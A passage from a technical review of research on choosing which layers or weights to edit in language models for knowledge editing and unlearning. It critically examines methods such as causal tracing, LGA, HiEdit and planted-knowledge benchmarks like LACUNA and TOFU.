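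Tracing helped most with fact forcing, where it added 3.2 points for fine-tuning at five layers and 2.7 points at one. Hase and colleagues attribute this gain to the noise that fact forcing shares with tracing, since the task differs from fact amplification only in its noisy input. But tracing added less than one point with ROME or MEMIT. Fact forcing also has little practical use, and even for this task they found it better to ignore tracing and always edit an early to middle layer.

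One possible explanation is that every layer adds to the same running representation, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. On this account, an edit can work at any layer able to supply a different fact, even if tracing shows that other layers normally carry the original one. The researchers still find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the place where information enters should matter.

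Tracing has been more useful for choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. The layer results show that tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose which layer to edit for that fact, but they don't show that layer 6 is a bad default for GPT-J. Testing whether tracing results averaged over many facts identify a good layer for the whole model requires comparing the traced layer with other fixed layers.

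### One layer for every fact

Datta and colleagues made that comparison on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They used five editing datasets and mainly R-ROME, a version of ROME that is more stable over successive edits. They call a layer "golden" if using it for every fact works about as well as editing each fact at its own best layer.

They measured rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly. They compared the average score when each fact was edited at its own best layer with the average when every fact was edited at the best single layer. On ZsRE, WikiRecent and CounterFact, the single layer scored at most 2.4 points lower on all three models. On WikiBio, it scored 0.9 points lower on LLaMA-2, but 6.4 points lower on GPT-2 XL (82.6 against 89.0 percent) and 7.6 points lower on Gemma-3 (85.4 against 93.0 percent).

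The paper bases part of its case on t-tests across 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its table shows no significant difference in six of them, but its text lists only five, leaving out LLaMA-2 on CounterFact. In the other nine, the fixed layer was significantly worse.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two choices are equivalent, since a test can miss a real difference when the sample is small or noisy. An equivalence test would set an acceptable loss in advance, such as two points, and check whether the data rule out a larger one. Here the fixed layer can never score higher than the best layer for each fact, because the best layer is defined as the one that scores highest. The size of the gap between them is more useful than the significance tests, since a gap of 0.9 points can be significant and still not matter in practice.

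The same gaps limit how much choosing a layer for each fact could help. Datta and colleagues found each fact's best layer by trying all of them, so no rule that picks one layer in advance could do better on this measure with the same editing method. Outside WikiBio, such a rule could gain very little. This limit applies to rewrite accuracy on single edits, not to side effects or long sequences of edits.

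### How far the best layer carries over

Users have to choose a layer before they see the facts they will edit. Datta and colleagues therefore split each dataset, swept the layers on about 10 percent of the facts, and tested the best-scoring layer on the rest. Its overall score, which averages rewrite accuracy with measures of generalization and side effects, was never more than 0.7 points below that of the best layer for the test facts. Brute-force search can therefore find a good layer using a small sample, which for WikiBio contained only 30 facts.

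The researchers also conclude that the best layer depends on the model but is largely independent of the data. The layers with the best overall score on each test set vary more than this suggests:

| Model | ZsRE | WikiBio | WikiCounterfact | WikiRecent | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 16 | 37 | 17 | 21 | 16 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (32 layers) | 7 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B (48 layers) | 19 | 15 | 41 | 21 | 11 |

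Layers chosen on different datasets often score about the same, so the choice between them often matters little. When the researchers chose a layer on one dataset and used it on another, rewrite accuracy was on average only 1.8 points lower than when they chose and used a layer on the same dataset.

Some cases were much worse than that average. On Gemma-3, the layer chosen on ZsRE reached 70.5 percent on WikiBio, compared with 85.2 percent for the layer chosen on WikiBio. On LLaMA-2, the layer chosen on CounterFact reached 84.0 percent on WikiBio, compared with 98.4 percent. WikiBio's answers are long biographical statements, so a layer that suits short answers may not suit them. The evidence that the best layer differs between models is stronger, and it agrees with the different windows that Park and Jo selected for their diffusion models.

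The best layer also depends on the metric. On ZsRE with GPT-2 XL, it was layer 19 for rewrite accuracy, 17 for rephrased questions and 29 for questions that require reasoning from the new fact. For locality, which measures how much unrelated knowledge stays the same, it was 47, the last layer. An edit that changes nothing has perfect locality, so choosing by locality alone can lead to a layer where editing has no effect.

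### Layer Gradient Analysis

Datta and colleagues call their gradient-based rule Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). For each sample query $Q_i$, it takes the old answer $K_i$ and the new answer $K'_i$ and computes the gradient of the model's prediction loss for each. It then selects the layer where the inner products of the two gradients have the largest sum:

$$G^* = \arg\max_L \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L} \ell(Q_i, K_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_L} \ell(Q_i, K'_i)$$

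$\theta_L$ is the MLP weights of layer $L$. The inner product is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. For example, a layer with gradients of length 3 and 4 and a cosine of 0.5 would score 6, while one with lengths 2 and 2 and a cosine of 0.9 would score 3.6. Computing the gradients gives scores for all layers at once.

It is not obvious why this should work. A positive inner product means a small gradient step toward the new answer also makes the old answer more likely. An edit is meant to replace the old answer, so one might expect a good layer to have a low or negative score.

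The paper's mathematical argument concerns the size of the weight change. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients for the old and new answers at one layer. To a first-order approximation, the smallest change that lowers the new answer's loss by $\delta$ has length $\delta / \|g'\|$. The inner product can't exceed $\|g\|\,\|g'\|$, so if $G$ is the largest $\|g\|$ at any layer and the inner product is positive,

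$$\frac{\delta}{\|g'\|} \le \frac{\delta\, G}{g^{\top} g'}$$

A larger LGA score therefore guarantees that a smaller change is enough. But the left side is the exact size of the smallest change, and it depends only on the new answer's gradient. If the goal is to keep the change small, the argument supports choosing the layer where $\|g'\|$ is largest and ignoring the old answer.

The researchers tested nearly this rule on WikiBio. It gave the same scores as LGA on LLaMA-2 and Gemma-3, but did much worse on GPT-2 XL, scoring 49.4 overall compared with LGA's 73.3. The old answer's gradient therefore made a difference on only one of the three models, and the derivation doesn't explain why it helped there. The two gradients may share a component that reflects the prompt and the type of answer it calls for, and this component could be a better guide than the new answer alone.

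LGA also has a setting of its own, a constant that determines how far a layer's score can fall outside the middle half of the distribution before LGA discards the layer as an outlier. LGA then picks the layer with the highest remaining score. The researchers set the constant to 1 in most experiments, but to 0.5 for edits that combine several facts and for edits to unstructured text.

### How LGA compares with tracing and a small sweep

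The paper reports that LGA's overall score on GPT-2 XL was 1.94 percent higher than tracing's in relative terms, averaged over datasets and three editing methods. Gains were larger in some other cases, such as on Gemma-3, where LGA raised rewrite accuracy on WikiBio from 68.2 to 81.2 percent.

A small sweep is a tougher competitor than tracing. Datta and colleagues report the scores for both but do not compare LGA directly with the sweep. Here are their overall scores with R-ROME for three datasets:

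| Dataset and model | Tracing | LGA | Sweep on 10% of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, GPT-2 XL | 78.9 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| ZsRE, LLaMA-2-7B | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| ZsRE, Gemma-3-12B | 75.1 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| WikiBio, GPT-2 XL | 71.7 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| WikiBio, LLaMA-2-7B | 79.6 | 81.7 | 87.7 |
| WikiBio, Gemma-3-12B | 66.8 | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| WikiRecent, GPT-2 XL | 69.7 | 70.0 | 71.1 |
| WikiRecent, LLaMA-2-7B | 74.6 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
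| WikiRecent, Gemma-3-12B | 64.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 |

(For ZsRE on GPT-2 XL, the paper prints 69.4 for tracing and 71.1 for LGA. The table gives the plain average of the four metrics instead, which is how the other entries are calculated.)

LGA scored 2.1 points above tracing on average and 2.8 points below the sweep, so it closed a little less than half of the gap between tracing and the sweep. The sweep has an advantage because it selects layers by the overall score, but users who care about that score can do the same.

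The overall score also obscures a trade-off between accuracy and locality. On ZsRE with Gemma-3, LGA raised accuracy on rephrased questions from 70.4 to 88.0 percent compared with tracing, but lowered locality from 94.2 to 77.4 percent. The traced layer is therefore the better choice when keeping the rest of the model unchanged matters most. A similar trade-off explains why tracing won overall with EMMET on GPT-2 XL, the only WikiBio configuration where it did. LGA's layer raised rewrite accuracy slightly, from 82.6 to 84.3 percent, but lowered locality from 38.9 to 27.9 percent.

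Tracing did better than random choice in the only test that included both. On ZsRE, the researchers drew three layers at random for each model and averaged their results. LGA's overall score was 8.69 percent higher than this average, and tracing also beat the average on all three models. But three draws from 32 or 48 layers make a noisy baseline, because one draw near the end of the network could lower the average considerably. Reporting the score of every layer would show how many of them LGA beats.

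LGA does not beat SaLEM (Salient Layers Editing Model), an earlier rule that uses only the gradient for the new answer, as consistently as the averages suggest. On GPT-2 XL, LGA's overall score was 29.4 percent higher on average, but SaLEM scored higher with all three editing methods on WikiRecent. With Gemma-3, SaLEM was also slightly better on WikiBio and much better at editing unstructured text (47.2 against 36.4). In a test of ten successive edits, LGA's average advantage was 511 percent, but this figure means little because it comes mainly from datasets where SaLEM's scores on GPT-2 XL were close to zero.

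LGA's clearest advantage is speed. On GPT-2 XL, it was about 30 to more than 60 times as fast as trying every layer, while tracing was sometimes no faster than trying them all. Sweeping 48 layers with 100 facts takes 4,800 edits, or about 16 hours on one GPU at the 12 seconds per ROME edit that Xu and colleagues measured. LGA would cut this to between 15 and 30 minutes. The search only has to run once per model and type of fact, so the time saved matters much more to someone who edits many models than to someone who will edit one model thousands of times.

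### Choosing layers for each fact

Some researchers choose a different site for each fact instead. In MOSE, Xu and colleagues select the layer with

$$l^* = \arg\min_l \left\| \frac{V^{(l)} - W^{(l)} K^{(l)}}{\|W^{(l)}\|_2\; \sigma(x W_{fc}^{(l)})} \right\|_F$$

The numerator is the change the edit needs in the layer's output. The denominator combines the size of the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ with $\sigma(x W_{fc}^{(l)})$, the layer's activation in response to the input $x$. As printed, the formula divides by a vector, so MOSE presumably uses the vector's length. The rule therefore tends to select a layer that responds strongly to the input and needs a relatively small change. Suppose one layer needs a change of 4 and has a denominator of 8, while another needs a change of 3 and has a denominator of 3. The rule picks the first layer because 4/8 is smaller than 3/3. MOSE then edits the selected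 layer and its two neighbours.

Xu and colleagues tested this rule on LLaMA-3-8B with CounterFact, adding the facts in successive batches. Editing ROME's preset layer worked worst, editing the selected layer worked better, and editing the selected layer with its neighbours worked best. The preset layer is a weak baseline, because a sweep might have found a better fixed layer. The test also did not compare the full method with editing a fixed group of three layers.

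Part of the gain could also come from spreading the edits across layers. If the rule sends different facts to different layers, each matrix receives fewer of the thousands of edits and accumulates less damage. Assigning facts to layers at random would have the same benefit, so without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether the rule finds the right layer for each fact.

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) trains a small neural network to select which weight matrices to edit. It extends RLEdit, which trains a separate small editing network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. HiEdit's selector takes the same gradients as input, scores a list of candidate matrices, and passes only the highest-scoring half to the editing network. The selector's reward during training depends on how much better the edit works with the chosen matrices than with all of them.

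This leaves much of the layer choice to earlier searches. Wang and colleagues set the number of matrices to edit by hand and took the candidate matrices from RLEdit. For Llama-3-8B, these were 12 matrices between layers 11 and 24 for ZsRE and 18 in layers 22 to 30 for CounterFact. The candidates for the two datasets barely overlap, which is another reason to doubt that the best layers depend only on the model, although RLEdit works differently from ROME.

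Unlike Xu and colleagues, they included random choice. The table shows results, in percent, for Llama-3-8B after 8,000 successive edits from ZsRE. Retention measures how well the model still reproduces the facts from the first edits.

| Matrices edited | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 (RLEdit) | 80.1 | 78.7 | 27.0 | 63.4 |
| Random six, during editing only | 81.0 | 79.4 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
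| Random six, during training and editing | 80.1 | 78.3 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| Six with the largest gradients | 74.6 | 72.8 | 23.3 | 58.9 |
| Six chosen by HiEdit | 83.6 | 81.9 | 41.8 | 73.7 |

The HiEdit paper says that its comparison with choosing layers at random uses an editing network design called MEND, but the HiEdit scores in that comparison, including 48.4 percent for specificity, match the paper's results for a different design, MALMEN. With the paper's MEND results instead, HiEdit's lead in specificity over the better random baseline shrinks from 14.8 to 8.2 points.

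Choosing matrices at random accounts for a large part of HiEdit's improvement over RLEdit. HiEdit improved retention by 10.3 points, and choosing six matrices at random during editing gave 6.3 of those. For specificity, random choice gave up to 6.6 of 14.8 points. Editing fewer matrices at a time evidently helps, whichever ones they are. HiEdit's remaining advantage suggests that some matrices are better to edit than others, but not that the best ones differ from fact to fact.

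HiEdit's own choices raise the same doubt, because the six matrices it uses most often might work nearly as well if the editor always used them. In a sample of 2,000 facts, it selected layer 13 more than 88 percent of the time, while random choice would select each matrix half the time. Wang and colleagues did find that layers 20 and 24 were favoured for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about disease, but they analysed only 32 facts and did not test whether using the disease layers for music facts makes the edits worse.

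The rule based on gradient size did worse than random choice. This is a reason to be cautious about gradient-based rules in general, but it doesn't directly contradict the results for LGA. LGA combines the gradients for old and new answers over many facts and picks one layer for ROME-like edits, whereas the gradient-size rule picks six matrices for each fact and passes them to a trained editing network.

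To test whether choosing layers for each fact is worthwhile, researchers would need to compare a selector with the best fixed set of the same number of layers, found using separate facts. They should also retrain the editing network for the fixed set, so that the selector has no advantage from training. Datta and colleagues found small gaps for single edits, which suggests that any benefit is more likely to appear in long sequences of edits, where later edits can affect earlier ones.

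### Sparse autoencoders and task vectors

*Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026) applies layer selection to a broader kind of edit, adding a task vector. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights, and adding it to the original model transfers what the model learned in fine-tuning. The study adds the vector only at selected layers of Gemma-3-4B. To select them, it uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden representation into many features, with only a few active at a time. Layers whose features respond specifically to the task score highest.

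The paper presents this as a principled way to isolate the weight changes that matter for the task. But it also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders learn similar features from randomly initialized and trained transformers, and that classifiers built on such features don't consistently beat simple baselines. A fair test would compare this method with adding the same task vector at an equal number of randomly chosen layers, and at the best layers from a small sweep.

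## Experiments in which the storage location is known

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a particular fact, so when a localization method gives poor results, the cause is hard to identify. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely predicts where an edit will succeed. Tracing may have identified the wrong layers, or it may have identified the layers that store the fact while edits to other layers work just as well. Several groups have tried to separate these explanations by making a model store new knowledge only in weights chosen beforehand.

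### Planting knowledge to grade localization methods

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue that grading a localization method by comparing its output with another method's is circular, because the comparison measures only whether the two methods agree. For example, two methods that both favour highly active neurons would agree even if those neurons were active on all text and stored nothing specific. A fair test needs a storage location that is known without relying on any localization method.

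In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created known storage locations by fine-tuning only selected value vectors. The second matrix of an MLP block contains one value vector per neuron, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. They took 156 sentences about things that became widely known only after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they fine-tuned a random 1 percent of the value vectors until the model had memorized the sentence, and kept all other weights fixed.

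The researchers then tested how well each localization method could find those vectors. In Pythia-6.9B, when each method selected 5 percent of the neurons in each layer, Hard Concrete, a method the researchers adapted from network pruning, found 76.4 percent of the correct neurons. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, found 27.2 percent, and random selection found 5 percent.

The researchers also tested the methods on text that the models had memorized during ordinary training. The storage location of this text was unknown, so they switched off the neurons that each method selected and checked what the model forgot. Switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons that Hard Concrete selected made Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7 percent of the target tokens on average. Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, which suggests that planted knowledge is a reasonable substitute for natural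 knowledge for evaluating localization methods.

Chang and colleagues switched neurons off instead of retraining them because gradient training can succeed even when the localization is poor. Most unlearning methods use gradient training, so the results from switching neurons off leave open whether knowing the location helps with unlearning.

### Unlearning at the planted location and elsewhere

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this on TOFU, the benchmark of questions about invented authors. They began with three existing localization methods and restricted unlearning to the tenth of the value vectors that each one ranked highest. A random tenth gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than any of the three, on both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The localization methods might simply have chosen badly, so the researchers planted the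 knowledge themselves:

1. Fine-tune the model on the retain set only. The result is the ideal outcome of unlearning, a model that has never seen the forget set.
2. Choose a random 10 percent of the value vectors and train only these on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing only the vectors that learned it (the "oracle" condition), or by changing only a different random 10 percent.

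They compared the two conditions under four objectives. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on the forget set, mostly on tokens the model predicts confidently. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to a frozen copy of the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". The fourth objective was RMU with its forget term at layer 21 and c = 2, the settings Wang and colleagues used on Llama-2-7B.

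A comparison at a single strength could favour one site by accident. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned almost completely and then averaged the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, which produced a range of strengths from none to full. Their score is the area under the resulting curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better:

| Objective | Llama-3.1-8B, other 10% | Llama-3.1-8B, oracle | OLMo-2-7B, other 10% | OLMo-2-7B, oracle |
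|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the true location never changed the score by more than 0.007, while the choice of objective changed it by about 0.13 on Llama and 0.20 on OLMo. None of the differences between locations was close to significant. The experiment used five random seeds, so it could have missed a true advantage of 0.02 or 0.03. However, the oracle led in only 9 of 16 comparisons when a second measure, forgetting at the point where utility has dropped by 5 percent, was included. A smaller test with synthetic phone numbers and email addresses gave a similar result, with scores of 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for the other vectors.

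Many weight changes could satisfy these objectives, because they specify only the model's output or the output of one layer. The researchers therefore also tried a stricter objective on Llama, training the output of every MLP block to match the output of the same block in the ideal model from step 1. Changing the other vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the planted ones.

The size of the regions helps to explain this. A tenth of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B is about 46,000 vectors with 4,096 entries each, or nearly 190 million weights, and the task was to forget 400 questions and their answers. A region that large has more than enough weights to cancel what the planted vectors contribute.

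Both regions are scattered over all layers, so the experiment cannot show whether one layer is better than another. It also measures only what the model outputs. When unlearning changes the other vectors, the planted ones keep their values, so the knowledge may still be there but suppressed by other parts of the model.

### LACUNA and the oracle

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test for hidden knowledge of this kind. They continued training two open models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the weights, leaving out the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Text about a person could update only that group's weights, while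 ordinary text could update all of them.

Three groups supply the forget set and three supply the retain set, so the knowledge to remove occupies 15 percent of the eligible weights. With groups of 1 or 2 percent, neither model memorized enough of the personal data. General ability stayed close to that of the original models.

After unlearning, each weight is scored by how much it changed, or by how far it moved back toward its value before planting. Localization precision is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside them. A method that ignores the location gets 0.5, and a perfectly precise one gets 1.

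The researchers tested AlphaEdit and two unlearning methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model and corrects for answer length, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. Their fourth method, OracleGrad, knows the true location. It applies gradient difference (gradient ascent plus a retain term) but changes only the weights that hold the forget set. These are the results when the models had to forget email addresses:

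| Model and method | Forget-set answer tokens still correct (%) | Retain-set answer tokens still correct (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
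| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

The oracle's high AUC is expected because it can change only weights in the forget groups. An AUC of 0.915 would result if about 83 percent of the weights it was allowed to change did so measurably and the rest did not.

The planted weights are scattered evenly through every matrix, so a method that picks whole layers or modules will score about 0.5 however well it picks. For AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the researchers also measured precision within the modules that each method can edit and found no improvement. LACUNA can therefore show that these methods don't single out the planted weights, but not whether they edit suitable layers.

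SimNPO had no such restriction and still scored only 0.512 to 0.516 across all fields and both models. On the 7B model, it also lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points depending on the field, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5. Part of that drop may come from the settings, because SimNPO used twice the oracle's learning rate on this model.

On the 7B model, MemFlex matched the oracle in the first three columns with an AUC of 0.500. But the probability the model gave to the correct retain-set answers fell almost to zero with MemFlex, while it stayed at 99.9 percent with the oracle.

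### What tuning could and couldn't fix

Boglioni and colleagues chose each method's settings by grid search, separately for each model, on one validation task (forgetting driver's licenses and retaining email addresses). They searched most extensively for AlphaEdit, varying the target layers, the cap on the size of the edit, the null-space cutoff, the number of gradient steps, the regularization and the data that represent old knowledge. More aggressive settings lowered accuracy on the forget and retain sets almost equally. When the 1B model had to forget email addresses, AlphaEdit damaged the retained answers slightly more than the ones it was meant to remove. With the other three kinds of data, it damaged the retained answers less than the ones it was meant to remove.

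The researchers attribute this lack of selectivity to the shared question-and-answer format, which gives the two sets similar activations. AlphaEdit's projection can't separate such similar keys, so a stronger or weaker setting tends to affect both sets together. Adding retain-set examples to the protected data on the 1B model did not solve the problem.

Knowing the storage location did not remove the need to tune strength either. OracleGrad's best forget weight was 5 on the 1B model and 1 on the 7B model, and its best learning rate differed by a factor of two between the two models.

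### Leakage after further training

To test whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only hidden it, the researchers trained the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate set of invented people. They then questioned each model up to 200 times about each of the 100 people it should have forgotten, and counted the people whose data it revealed at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked much of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked the least.

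The pattern had exceptions. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle, despite its near-random precision. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. SimNPO and OracleGrad tended to leak the same people's data, perhaps because some entries are harder to forget with any method. The 7B model leaked less than the 1B model overall, which may be due as much to a weak attack as to better forgetting.

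Boglioni and colleagues take the oracle's results as evidence that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. The comparison can't establish this, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its objective as well as its location. It also changes only 15 percent of the eligible weights, and changing fewer weights might reduce side effects wherever they are. The missing control is gradient difference restricted to a random 15 percent of the weights, equivalent to the comparison Lee and colleagues made. If that version leaked much more than the oracle, the advantage would have to come from the location.

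### When the better intervention is the same for every fact

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that finding where knowledge is stored and choosing where to unlearn it are separate problems. They planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's own weights (the backbone) or a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices alongside them.

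A localization score identified the route with an AUC of 0.981. The researchers then used NPO to unlearn each of 36 facts twice, once by changing the backbone and once by changing a LoRA adapter, with about 6 million editable weights each time. Changing the adapter gave the better result for 35 facts. The better choice matched the fact's storage location for only 17 of the 36.

The figure of 17 follows almost entirely from LoRA's success, so it is little evidence that the location is misleading. The localization test used 18 pairs, so presumably half of the facts were in the backbone and half in LoRA. If LoRA wins every time but once, the winner can match the location only 17 or 19 times, depending on which kind of fact is the exception. Even a perfect localization method would identify the winner no more often than that, so the useful rule in this experiment is to unlearn with LoRA every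 time.

LoRA's advantage may come partly from a difference in strength. Both options used the same number of training steps and about the same number of editable weights, but a LoRA update is the product of two trained matrices, so the same training can change the model by a different amount. Trying several learning rates for each option would show how much of the advantage remains.

### The Intervention Score

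To choose weights in advance, Qian and colleagues estimate what the planned unlearning update would do to each group of weights. Let $u$ be the direction of the first update, so that a small step subtracts a multiple of $u$ from the weights, and let $\nabla \ell_q$ be the gradient of the loss on a diagnostic set $q$. For the weights in group $g$, the predicted effect is

$$e_{g,q} = -\langle \nabla_g \ell_q,\, u_g \rangle$$

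A positive value means that the update would raise the loss on that set. This is the G-effect of Wang and colleagues with the opposite sign, computed for one group of weights at a time. The researchers use four diagnostic sets: the forget set ($F$), the retain set ($R$), protected behaviour that the retain set doesn't cover ($P$), and neutral text ($N$). The Intervention Score is

$$s(g) = \frac{e_{g,F} - d_g}{\epsilon + |e_{g,N}|}, \qquad d_g = \max(0,\, e_{g,P},\, e_{g,R})$$

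where $d_g$ is the worse of the two kinds of predicted damage, or zero if the update would cause neither, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the predicted forgetting minus this damage, and the denominator penalizes groups whose change would affect all text. Here is the calculation for two made-up groups of two weights each, with $\epsilon$ small enough to ignore:

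| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Update direction $u_g$ | (2, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Forget-set gradient | (−3, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Effect on forget loss, $e_{g,F}$ | 7 | 3 |
| Effect on retain loss, $e_{g,R}$ | 5 | −0.5 |
| Effect on protected behaviour, $e_{g,P}$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Effect on neutral text, $e_{g,N}$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | (7 − 5) / 1 = 2 | (3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 5 |

For group A, the effect on the forget loss is −[(−3)(2) + (1)(−1)] = 7. A method based only on the size of the forget-set gradient would select A, but the Intervention Score ranks B higher because changing A would do nearly as much harm as good.

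Dividing by the neutral effect can give a high score to a group even when changing it would achieve almost nothing. For example, a group with a forgetting effect of 0.03, no predicted damage and a neutral effect of 0.001 would score about 30, higher than both A and B. The choice of $\epsilon$ determines how often this happens. The score also describes only the first small step, before the optimizer rescales the update.

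In the main experiments, each group is one value vector. The method ranks all the vectors and makes the highest-scoring ones editable, up to a fixed number of weights.

### The best site depends on the objective

The score includes the update direction because the best weights to update depend on the objective. On data derived from TOFU, Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of value vectors for NPO and SimNPO, and the two sets shared only about a quarter of their vectors.

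They found a similar dependence when they used LACUNA's 7B model to compare ten ways of choosing value vectors. Their measure is forgetting minus collateral damage, averaged over 12 runs. The table shows four of the ten:

| Selection method | NPO score | NPO rank | SimNPO score | SimNPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1 | 1.33 | 8 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| FILA | 5.36 | 8 | 1.61 | 2 |
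| Random | 5.11 | 9 | 1.04 | 10 |

The rank correlation between the NPO and SimNPO results across all ten methods is only about 0.33, although SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. Projected Causal performed best with NPO, but seven of the other methods did better than it with SimNPO.

The researchers then compared their method directly with three strong alternatives under each objective. Its average was higher in all six comparisons, by 0.43 to 0.85 points with NPO and 0.50 to 0.57 with SimNPO. Chance may account for some of this difference. Projected Causal's average under NPO fell from 6.54 in the first comparison to 5.76 in the second, a larger change than the 0.43-point gap between it and the researchers' method. Testing all methods on the same seeds reduces this noise, but Projected Causal still scored higher in 4 of the 12 runs.

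On the TOFU data, their method beat random choice by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. Random choice beat seven of the nine other competing methods under both objectives, consistent with Lee and colleagues' findings. On LACUNA, random choice ranked close to last. The benchmarks differ in their models, data and scoring, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

Results with gradient difference were mixed. Across the four kinds of personal data, Projected Causal averaged 109.7 and the new method 102.6. Four other rivals also scored higher than the new method, and three scored lower. Most of the gap came from birth cities, where Projected Causal led by 28.5 points. Without birth cities, the new method led by 0.01 points, but the researchers excluded them after seeing the results, and Projected Causal led by 0.86 when they repeated the test with new seeds. Scores above 100, compared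 with about 6 for NPO, suggest that the measure keeps rising as gradient ascent increases the forget loss. If so, some of these differences may reflect how far a method overshot rather than how well it chose its weights.

### Changing the site during training

The best weights to change may also shift as unlearning proceeds. Qian and colleagues therefore added a step that can revise the selection near the end. In the experiments on the TOFU data, it works like this:

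1. Train for 160 of the 200 steps with the original selection.
2. Train for 20 more steps twice from that point, once with the original selection and once after replacing its lowest-scoring 1 percent with the best unselected vectors.
3. If the replacement helps by more than a set threshold, return to step 160 and finish the run with 0, 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percent replaced. Keep the version with the best final score.

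With gradient difference on LACUNA, this raised the score by 0.165 on average, but the median gain was only 0.0025 because the threshold prevented any revision in six of the 12 runs, leaving their scores unchanged. The median gain in the other six was 0.365, which is still small compared with a score of about 100. In a repeat with new seeds, the selection changed in two of nine runs, and the average gain was 0.01.

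The method could not have done worse than the original selection, because the original is always one of the five candidates and the researchers picked among them by final score. Once the threshold triggers it, the procedure is a small grid search. Its advantage is that it takes about 1.45 times the computation of an ordinary run, compared with 16 times for trying all five candidates at five points during training.

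### Why the experiments seem to disagree

LACUNA's oracle suggests that the true location helps, while the other two planting experiments suggest that it doesn't. The table compares their designs:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge is | 10% of value vectors, in all layers | 15% of eligible weights, scattered one by one | The backbone or a LoRA adapter |
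| Alternative to the true location | Another random 10% | Methods that don't know the location | The other of the two |
| Objective | The same for both locations | Different for the oracle and its rivals | NPO for both |
| What they measured | Forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention and later leakage | Forgetting minus damage |

The difference in the outcomes measured probably matters most, because only Boglioni and colleagues trained their unlearned models further to see whether the planted knowledge would come back. Changing any of many sets of weights might suppress an answer equally well, but the suppression might last longer when the changed weights are the ones that hold the knowledge. Applying the same further training to the models from Lee and colleagues' two conditions would test this directly, since both conditions used the same objective and number of weights.

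Later leakage can't explain the whole disagreement, because even before any attack the oracle forgot more than SimNPO, and it did less harm to general ability. Differences in the objectives and in the methods being compared offer a simpler explanation for these results. Lee and colleagues changed only the location and found no effect, but the oracle also had a different objective and far fewer editable weights than an unrestricted method.

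Granularity also matters. LACUNA's planted weights are individual entries scattered through each matrix, so no choice of layers or value vectors can isolate them. When Qian and colleagues ran their selection method on LACUNA, every value vector they could choose contained some weights from the forget groups and many more from outside them. Those runs compare selection rules but don't test how much knowing the true location helps. Their experiment with the backbone and LoRA has the opposite problem, because its two options are so different that one does better almost regardless of where the fact is stored.

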